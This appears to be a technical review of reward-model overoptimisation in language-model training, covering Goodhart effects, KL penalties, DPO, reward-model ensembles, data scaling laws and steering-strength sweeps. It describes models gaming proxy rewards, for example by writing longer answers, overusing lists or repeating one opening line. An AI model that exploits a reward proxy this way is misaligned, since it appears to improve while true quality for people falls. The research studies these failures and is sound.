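The simplest model of proxy error doesn't explain why gold reward would fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, with the gold reward and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for quality and lucky noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. Gold reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it never falls.

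Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the proxy reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where extra length helps.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically that a KL penalty may offer no protection. The paper splits the proxy reward into true utility and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a model can get huge proxy rewards on a tiny share of its answers while hardly moving from the reference policy.

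For example, suppose one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000, and a model changes so that one in a thousand does. Its average proxy reward rises by at least about 1, while its KL divergence from the reference policy rises by only 0.013 nats. With an exponential tail, the original chance of such an error would be more like e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the same change would add about 1 nat. With a heavy tail, shifting probability to even larger errors brings the KL divergence closer to zero without reducing the gain in reward. Proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the model stays as close to the reference policy as the penalty requires and is no more useful than that policy. A plot of gold reward against KL divergence would not reveal the problem, since the model would stay near the origin.

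Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that training produces them. They also examined two open reward models, using up to 30,000 sampled texts and a search for high-scoring ones, and the scores looked light-tailed. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Neither case matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, which Kwa and colleagues think happens because errors depend on utility.

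One of their small examples shows how this can happen without heavy tails. True quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from average, but for the rest it has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers. Mild selection improves quality, but extreme selection brings it back to the average.

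### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without first building a reward model. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, it minimises

−log σ(λ [log π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) − log π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)])

where σ is the logistic function. Training makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂, compared with the reference policy, and a smaller λ lets the model move further away.

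DPO can also overoptimise, even though it has no reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of λ each. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat one written by a person. For all three methods, this win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Models with a small λ often did best after a quarter of one pass over the data, and got worse for the rest of it. The largest model trained with IPO was an exception, with little or no decline.

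The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they aren't enough to determine the curve's exact form.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that discourages long answers. It changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the decline, and it did worse than ordinary DPO when λ kept the model close to the reference policy. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on how far the model moves from that policy. They could not have found the peak by watching training statistics, because neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs tracked the win rate within a given model size.

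Their explanation is that the pairs leave too much undetermined. A prompt might have three possible answers and contradictory data, with one person preferring the first answer to the second and another preferring the second to the first. The loss depends only on the relative probability of those two answers. A model that gives each a probability of one half minimises the loss, but so does a model that puts almost all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has rated, and splits the rest equally between the first two.

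In a more recent experiment, overoptimisation reversed a comparison between reward models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models with an online form of DPO, in which a judge model picks the better of two fresh stories at each step. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, served as the gold reward, comparing stories in pairs to give each model an Elo rating.

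In one pair of runs, both judges had 4 billion parameters and reasoned before giving a verdict, but only one had special training for judging stories. The model that learned from the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The model that learned from the untrained judge had a lower peak but was rated 542 at that step, so the untrained judge looks better if the runs are compared at the end of training rather than at their peaks.

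A sweep of λ in the same study showed no peak. As λ fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, apart from one small dip. The KL divergence at those two ratings was only about 0.06 and 0.9, though these figures come from smoothed records. The sweep supports a weaker penalty within the range tested, but Raychev and colleagues do not identify the best value, which may lie outside that range.

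### Do ensembles of reward models shift the curve?

If overoptimisation comes from errors in one reward model, combining several with different errors might prevent it. Two groups tested this in 2023 with ensembles of five reward models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained each member on the same data with a different random seed. They combined the five scores r₁ to r₅ in three ways:

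- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, so that an answer does well only if every member likes it
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement

They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong because human raters often disagree.

For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, gold reward never fell under the two cautious rules, up to the largest n tested, 12,500. The plain mean overoptimised when labels were noisy. At n = 12,500, all three rules improved gold reward over single models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages probably overstate the gain over a well-tuned single model, because single models that had passed their peak would have done better at a smaller n.

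In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which reduced performance considerably. This comparison is better evidence that ensembles shift the curve, because it tests ensembles and a single model at several penalty strengths.

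Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pre-trained five copies of each reward model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The reinforcement learning curves show gold reward against KL divergence, with a new model trained at each of several values of λ. Ensembles with separate pre-training had better curves than ensembles with shared pre-training or single models. The order was the same for best-of-n. On a summarisation task with 3-billion-parameter reward models, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's answers 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pre-training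 and 90% for one with separate pre-training.

But measured quality could still fall as optimisation increased. For the most diverse ensembles, scores from the main evaluator, a larger reward model, fell only when the ensemble members were of the smallest size. Scores from a second evaluator, which was not trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimisation.

All five members shared some errors, which averaging can't remove. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness against an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The members' scores generally varied more on answers unlike their training data, but optimisation led the model to some answers of this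 kind that all five overrated.

Ensembles therefore shift the curve and usually delay the fall in true quality, but they don't make unlimited optimisation safe. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists later variants that average the weights of several reward models or route each answer to specialised parts of one model. Averaging avoids running every member separately, while routing generally makes the reward model slower to run.

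### How much optimisation a given amount of data supports

If a reward model trained on more comparisons is harder to exploit, the right amount of optimisation should depend on the amount of data. Gao and colleagues varied the data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting model, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

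√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so more data doesn't help when K is small, and more optimisation doesn't help when M is small.

Their theory treats optimisation as picking one item from a large pool. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The model's only information about the rewards is the results of M pairwise comparisons. Two separate arguments then limit the expected gain Δ.

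1. **The KL limit.** The starting model picks answers without regard to reward. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits a model that has moved by at most K nats to Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).
2. **The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Every other answer is average as far as the model can tell. It can't do better than the best of the compared answers, and the best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. More exactly, Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

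Both limits apply whether the comparison labels are exact or noisy. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and reward models that come within a constant factor of these limits, so neither limit can be much lower in general.

Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the data limit slowly. With p = 1, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations at 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 at a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by 38%. The two limits also imply that optimisation should stop at a value of K that grows in line with log(pM). At 1,000 comparisons, they meet at 7.6 nats, or about n = 5,400 in best-of-n sampling.

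Beyond that point the theoretical limit is flat. It can't fall, because a model that is allowed to move further doesn't have to. Optimising against the theory's reward model wouldn't lower expected quality either, because that reward model scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data. Overoptimisation requires a reward model that is more confident than its data justify, which the theory doesn't include.

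The experiments test how the highest point of the curve depends on M. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n, and they fitted these maxima with a + b·f(M). These are the fits for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies with exact labels.

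| f(M) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Growth is clearly logarithmic or close to it, but the square root is harder to establish. For the smallest proxies, the tests showed no significant difference between √log M and log M, and with noisy labels log M fitted very slightly better. With exact labels, √log M fitted the larger proxies better, under both best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, R² for √log M fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

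These results don't settle whether gold reward falls or merely flattens after its peak. Aouad and colleagues plot gold reward against n for four amounts of data, but their fits and significance tests use only the highest point of each curve, and they don't estimate a decline. They also didn't fit how the best n grows with M, so the advice on K rests mainly on the theory. A developer can't copy their procedure directly, because it uses gold reward to find the best n. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the measured benefit of more data includes the benefit of more varied prompts.

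### What a simulated gold reward shows about people

In all of these experiments, a model supplied the scores for true quality, which made the curves affordable. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score the answers for 1,000 prompts at n = 12,500, and paying people to rate answers at every strength would have cost far more. A simulated judge also gives researchers a known target, so they can measure exactly how far a proxy departs from it and how that gap changes with data or model size. The experiments are good evidence that imperfect learning from comparisons is enough to produce a peak.

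These results are weak evidence about where the peak would be for human raters. Gao and colleagues point out that their design covers only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people want. For example, raters may choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would still inherit that error, and a model trained against it could get worse for people while its gold reward kept rising.

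The gold model may also share mistakes with the proxies, which would hide some of the damage. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they measured more overoptimisation with an independent evaluator than with one trained on the same data as the proxies. Their result suggests that a simulated gold reward can make true quality appear to peak later than it does.

In Raychev and colleagues' study, the gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this is weak evidence of how well it judges stories that a model has optimised. Training against judges that gave a verdict without reasoning usually led to higher gold ratings than training against judges that reasoned first. When a different, larger model compared the best outputs from both kinds of training in two settings, it preferred those from training against the non-reasoning judges in only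 42 of 80 cases. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories that the gold judge rated so highly began with the same line.

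## Can KL divergence put different training methods on one axis?

KL divergence is a usable common measure of how far, in one statistical sense, different training methods move a model from its reference policy, but it is a poor measure of how hard they optimise the model. Two methods at the same KL may have exploited the reward model to very different degrees, or reduced the model's other abilities by different amounts.

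Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) does compare methods this way, ranking them by how much reward they gain at a given KL. Both groups observed that reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, which Gao and colleagues took as a fault in KL as a measure and Monteiro Paes and colleagues took as a fault in reinforcement learning.

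### How each method spends KL

The KL of best-of-n grows roughly with log n, so going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds only about 2.3 nats. Each step of reinforcement learning updates the model produced by the previous step. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Gold reward took far more KL to rise, and later to fall, than it did with best-of-n.

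KL worked well within a single method, giving the smooth fitted curves of the previous section. Comparing methods by KL is harder, because reinforcement learning may still be improving at a KL where best-of-n has passed its peak. Comparing them at that KL would match the distance moved but not the stage of optimisation.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked higher than best-of-n.

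### The best possible gain at a given KL

Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat KL as a cost, standing for the general ability that a model may lose as it moves away from the reference policy. They ask how much reward any method could gain for that cost. The usual training objective, expected reward minus λ times KL, has a known exact solution:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference policy's answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model gives the same answers as the reference policy but favours those with high rewards, more strongly when λ is small. Their first theorem follows in four steps, for any one prompt:

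1. Take logarithms and rearrange: r = λ log(π_λ/π_ref) + λ log Z.
2. Average over the ideal model's answers. Its mean reward is λ KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) + λ log Z.
3. Average over the reference policy's answers. Its mean reward is −λ KL(π_ref ‖ π_λ) + λ log Z.
4. Subtract the second mean from the first. The gain is λ [KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_λ)].

KL divergence generally differs between the two directions. The sum of both directions, shown in the brackets, is the Jeffreys divergence, so the best achievable gain is λ times the Jeffreys divergence between the reference policy and the ideal model.

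That formula is no help in advance, since computing it requires the ideal model. The second theorem removes the difficulty by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the reference policy:

gain = Cov(r, exp(r/λ)/Z)

The second term in the covariance is a weight, the factor by which the ideal model makes an answer more or less likely. To estimate the gain, researchers sample answers from the reference policy, score them, and subtract the plain average score from the weighted average score. The KL is the weighted average score divided by λ, minus log Z. Researchers can trace the whole frontier without training anything by repeating the calculation on the same samples at many values of λ.

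Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, their rewards are 0 and 1, and λ = 1. The weights are 0.54 and 1.46, so the better answer's probability rises from 50% to 73% and the gain is 0.23. The KL is 0.11 nats in one direction and 0.12 in the other, which add up to the gain of 0.23, as the theorem requires.

### Where the square-root law fits

Earlier work had found that reward grows roughly with the square root of KL, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their theorem as disproving this. It does disprove it as a general law, but the two results agree when rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with variance σ². Weighting a normal distribution by exp(r/λ) raises its mean by σ²/λ and leaves its variance alone, so

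gain = σ²/λ

KL = (σ²/λ)² / 2σ² = σ²/2λ²

The second line gives √(2 KL) = σ/λ, and therefore

gain = σ√(2 KL)

KL is the same in both directions here, so the Jeffreys divergence is σ²/λ², and multiplying it by λ gives the gain again. Aouad and colleagues derived the same KL limit by another route for normally distributed rewards.

The square-root law can be wrong for other distributions. In the two-answer example, σ is 0.5, and the law predicts a gain of 0.24 at λ = 1, which is close to the true value. As λ approaches zero, the KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The law then predicts a gain of 0.59, although no model can gain more than 0.5.

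The normal case also makes it easy to check how close best-of-n should come to the limit. The table compares the expected value of the highest of n draws with the limit, σ√(2 KL), both in units of σ.

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

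Best-of-n gets between 91% and 95% of what is possible, with no tuning at all.

### Real methods against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested best-of-n and two reinforcement learning algorithms on safety and summarisation. The algorithms were PPO, which Gao and colleagues also used, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and BeaverTails prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For summarisation, they used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and Reddit posts. They estimated the frontier from 10,000 answers per prompt.

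The table gives the highest reward gain within the KL range the frontier covers, which extends to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summarisation.

| Method | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n, n up to 10,000 | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best of the sweep | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best of the sweep | 2.084 | 0.214 |

GRPO reached 77% of the limit on safety and 73% on summarisation, and PPO reached 75% and 55%. The best PPO run on summarisation was so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted a steadier one, with a gain of 0.187, in their main comparison. These maxima occur at different KL values, so they are not a matched comparison. However, both algorithms stayed well below the frontier at every KL tested.

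Best-of-n and the limit nearly tie partly because the limit was estimated by reweighting 10,000 samples, which can't produce a KL above log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. At 9.14 nats, almost all the weight must be on the highest-scoring sample for each prompt. Best-of-10,000 also picks the highest-scoring sample, so the two had to nearly agree at the high-KL end of the curve. The agreement at lower KL is better evidence that best-of-n is close to the limit, and it is what we would expect from the normal case.

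It is also unclear how much of the shortfall is due to PPO itself rather than its settings. Across 13 combinations of settings on the safety task, PPO's highest gain ranged from 0.918 to 2.084, so a wider search might narrow the gap. GRPO's highest gain varied less, from 1.886 to 2.117 across 13 combinations.

A more basic limitation is that this frontier scores each model on the reward it was optimised for. For an ideal model, that reward can only rise as KL increases, so the frontier can't show overoptimisation. A method could be on the frontier even if its true quality has started to fall. Gao and colleagues found that the method that used KL less efficiently reached the higher gold reward, so efficient use of KL may not indicate higher true quality.

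The covariance formula itself can handle two rewards. If r′ is the gold reward and r the proxy, the gold gain from optimising the proxy perfectly is

gold gain = Cov(r′, exp(r/λ)/Z)

and this can fall as λ shrinks. Aouad and colleagues made essentially this calculation, weighting 8,192 answers per prompt by proxy reward and averaging their gold rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the proxy's error enters through an exponential of the error divided by λ, so a weaker penalty magnifies it. They also prove that averaging more reward models removes the resulting loss if the models' errors cancel out on average. The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested did not meet that condition, because all their members shared some errors.

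### What KL counts and what it overlooks

KL measures every change in a model's answers, including changes that nobody cares about. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways that raise KL without affecting proxy or gold reward. Suppose a reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes the model open every answer that way but changes nothing else. The KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats, about the same as for best-of-n at n = 270.

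They also note the opposite case, where a tiny but well-aimed change alters behaviour a great deal. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a request for help with a weapon, and the reference policy complies 1% of the time. If the trained model always complies and is otherwise unchanged, the average KL is only 0.005 nats. This is the more serious problem for safety work, since a harmful change may affect very few prompts.

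KL divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. Most of the studies here measure it on answers sampled from the trained model. If that model stops giving some answer, its KL in this direction can stay small, while the KL measured on the reference policy's answers becomes infinite. Readers therefore can't compare KL figures unless researchers state which direction they used.

### Errors in measuring KL

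For best-of-n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and use the same two-answer model as above to show how large the error can be. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, however large n becomes. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and grows without limit as n increases.

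The formula fails when the model is likely to produce the same answer twice among its n samples. It is accurate if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than 1. At n = 1,000, every answer's probability must be far below one in a million. Long, open-ended answers can meet this condition, but a one-word verdict or a stock refusal can't. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the probability ε of the selected answer under the reference policy. It is close to the old formula when ε is far below 1/n, and close to −log ε when ε is far above 1/n.

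Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the new estimate, while Gao and colleagues used the old formula and found that best-of-n uses less KL than reinforcement learning. The old formula can only overstate the KL of best-of-n, so the true difference is at least as large as Gao and colleagues reported.

Trained models have no formula for KL, and computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible text. Researchers instead sample answers from the trained model (π) and average the log of the ratio of its probability for each answer to the reference model's (π_ref). *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that this estimate is right on average but very noisy, and can even be negative, which a true KL never is. A popular correction, built into many training libraries, adds π_ref/π − 1 to each term. The corrected estimate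 can't go below zero, but its variance can be unbounded.

Their alternative uses the same sampled answers. At each position, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds up the results. Its variance is never higher than that of the plain average, and it needs no extra computation. In tests on GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates.

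The choice of KL estimator can affect the model as well as the measurement, because training with a KL penalty also requires an estimate. When Amini and colleagues used their method during training, the resulting models were more often on the Pareto frontier of reward against KL. So two studies of the same algorithm could report different curves because their software estimated KL differently.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

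The best-known comparison of training methods at equal KL is between offline and online methods, which differ in where the training answers come from. Offline methods, such as ordinary DPO, learn from a fixed set of labelled pairs. In online methods, the model writes new answers during training, and a preference model picks the better one. Offline training was becoming popular in 2024 because it was simpler and cheaper, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined its disadvantages compared with online training.

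Tang and colleagues used one loss function, IPO, for both offline and online training, so that only the source of the answers differed. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the gold standard and relabelled four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. For the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on these labels. For the online runs, they first used the labels to train a proxy preference model of the same size. They scored each checkpoint by how often the gold model preferred its answers to those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

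Under both kinds of training, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Online training generally did better at the same KL, and it had the higher peak on all four datasets. The gap between the peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

Uneven tuning is an unlikely explanation. The offline results pooled runs with different learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, whereas online training used a single configuration throughout. Earlier work had tuned that configuration extensively, but only on the summarisation task.

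The higher peaks are more persuasive than the gap at equal KL, because we can compare the best model from each kind of training without assuming that KL is a fair axis. The gap does depend on that assumption, though less than a comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-n would, because the two kinds of training share a loss function. Tang and colleagues estimated KL from 256 prompts, so small differences in KL may be noise.

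Follow-up experiments ruled out some simple explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Saving all the answers from an online run, shuffling them and using them for offline training hardly improved the results, except on the chat dataset. Answers from the final, high-performing online models did not help much either. The gap also remained with larger models and with a different type of loss function. Training data close to what the starting model would write did help, and such data resembles the first stage of online training.

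Direct replications at equal KL are hard to find. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) starts from Tang and colleagues' result and suggests that it arises because regularisation works badly when it relies only on answers the current model did not write. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports new data from a narrow task, adjusting sound settings through conversation. It compares offline DPO with online GRPO at penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and finds that DPO-trained models stop producing validly formatted output when the penalty is low.

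That result points the same way, but it compares the two methods at the same λ, not the same KL. The same λ can let one algorithm move the model much further than another, so matching λ doesn't ensure equal strength. GRPO also received an explicit penalty for every badly formatted answer, which alone could explain why its answers stayed well formatted.

### Other axes

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning give more similar curves when plotted against proxy reward than against KL divergence, and both methods directly increase proxy reward. However, using it as the axis requires every method to optimise the same reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, and scores from different reward models are not on a common scale. A method may also raise proxy reward without improving quality, as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

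Compute is closer than KL to what a developer pays, and comparing methods by compute can change their ranking completely. Best-of-n is almost optimal per nat, but it generates n answers per request. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute up front and then generates one answer per request. If training takes as much compute as generating 10 million answers, reinforcement learning uses less in total than best-of-100 after about 100,000 requests. Beirami and colleagues discuss a variant of best-of-n that selects block by block as the text is written. It generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL with an n one-tenth as large, a saving in compute that a KL axis doesn't show. Tang and colleagues chose not to match compute. Matching it would have favoured offline training, which needs neither new samples nor a separate preference model.

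The most direct alternative to KL is to measure lost capability, since KL is mainly meant as a proxy for how much capability a model retains. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how good a proxy it is in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on example answers, with different settings. They then plotted Pareto frontiers of performance on the new task against performance on six older benchmarks. Models trained with reinforcement learning lost almost nothing on the older benchmarks, while supervised models with similar scores on the new tasks lost much more.

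KL explained most of this difference. Across both kinds of training, a curve based on KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the model closest to its starting point. A model trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. How far the model moved therefore seemed to matter more than the algorithm, which is good evidence for KL as a common axis when the side effect being measured is forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task and in the less usual direction, from the original model to the trained one.

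*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Reinforcement learning again had smaller KL and smaller losses on other tasks, but the correlation between the two across all models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. A linear fit therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and some models with larger KL forgot less. The KL estimates came from 100 examples, so measurement noise may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

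Because this link varies so much, KL is a quick first check for lost ability, not a substitute for testing it. Benchmarks also work for interventions that KL handles badly. For example, a filter that replaces blocked answers with a fixed notice has a very large KL on those prompts even if every block is correct, because the model would almost never write that notice. However, six benchmarks can reveal losses only in the abilities they test.

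## What do sweeps of steering strength show that one coefficient hides?

Sweeps of the steering coefficient have shown that the ranking of steering methods depends on how much quality a developer is willing to lose, and that raising the coefficient sometimes doesn't produce more of the behaviour. They can also show whether a lower coefficient would have kept most of the intended change with less damage.

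### How steering works

Raj's method, contrastive activation addition, adds α times a steering vector to a model's activations at one layer for every token of its answer. Raj built each vector from between 204 and 900 questions by averaging, across those questions, the difference between the activations for an answer that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite. In three of the four models tested, each token's activations are a list of 4,096 numbers.

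The best layer for steering varies between models. Raj searched the layers of four models and found that steering worked best 35% to 52% of the way through three of them, but 63% to 70% of the way through the fourth, Qwen2.5 7B.

The same α can be a slight nudge at one layer and overwhelming at another, because the size of the activations changes with depth and from model to model. Raj therefore also reports a relative measure,

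η = |α| · m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the model's activations at that layer. Suppose the vector has length 5 in two models, but the activations have an average length of 50 in one and 12.5 in the other. At α = 2, η is 0.2 in the first model and 0.8 in the second.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into the intervention. The method scales the steering vector to length 1, then multiplies it by a fraction of each token's activation length, so a setting of 0.3 always adds a vector 30% as long as the activation it changes.

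Coefficients from different methods are even harder to compare. In the sweeps by Yang and colleagues, most methods that add a vector used coefficients from 0.2 to 5, but one, StepODESteer, used 10 to 1,100 on the smaller model. Some methods rotate the activations instead, so their strength is an angle and η doesn't apply.

η describes the size of a push, not its effect. Raj steered each of seven behaviours at η = 0.2 and measured how much the other six changed. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the model's depth, but only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the six other depths tested. Comparing methods fairly therefore requires measured benefits and side effects, not just equal values of η.

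### Nineteen steering methods against prompting

SteerScope, a test suite by Yang and colleagues, compares 23 methods on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Nineteen steer activations, two use prompts and two use fine-tuning. Each is meant to make the model work a given theme into its answers, whatever the question. The suite has 500 themes, though the slower tests use 50.

The suite has 15 measures. The benefit is concept expression, for which GPT-4o-mini judges from 0 to 2 how clearly an answer expresses the theme. Eleven measures cover side effects:

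- relevance to the question, and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness, and two kinds of social bias
- the success rate of harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones

The last three measures test whether the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects into one number,

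S(α) = (1/11) · Σ [x_j(0) − x_j(α)] / s_j

where x_j(α) is the score on measure j at coefficient α, arranged so that higher is better, and s_j is the range of that measure. At S = 0.10, the scores have fallen by an average of 10% of their ranges.

On both models, no activation steering method achieved more concept expression than prompting without greater combined side effects. For example, the A-PSR method raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with combined side effects of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.12.

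In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They then developed A-PSR, which adds a learned vector at every layer, with a separate weight for each token. It is trained to reproduce the activations that a prompt would cause. An overall coefficient still controls the strength.

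In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench, an earlier benchmark, scoring 0.87 against 0.73 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.12 against 1.08 on the larger one. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency, each out of 2. An answer that gets 1 for either concept expression or relevance, and 2 for the other two measures, scores 1.5. A method can therefore raise its score by expressing the concept more strongly, even if its answers become less relevant to the question. On the smaller model, A-PSR averaged 1.06 for concept expression against prompting's 0.72, but 1.43 for relevance against 1.76.

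SteerScope shows the same pattern. The table gives results on the larger model for 50 themes, with each adjustable method set to the coefficient that gave it the best AxBench-style score. All figures are changes on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Coefficient | Concept expression gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each theme | none | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
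| Fixed prompt | none | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 2.5 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS (vector trained on preferred answers) | 12 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| S-PSR (A-PSR at one layer) | 2.5 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| DiffMean (difference of average activations) | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR expresses the theme more strongly than the written prompt, the baseline in Yang and colleagues' main finding, but it loses more relevance and fluency. The finding therefore doesn't mean that prompting is better at every level of concept expression, because steering reached levels that this prompt did not.

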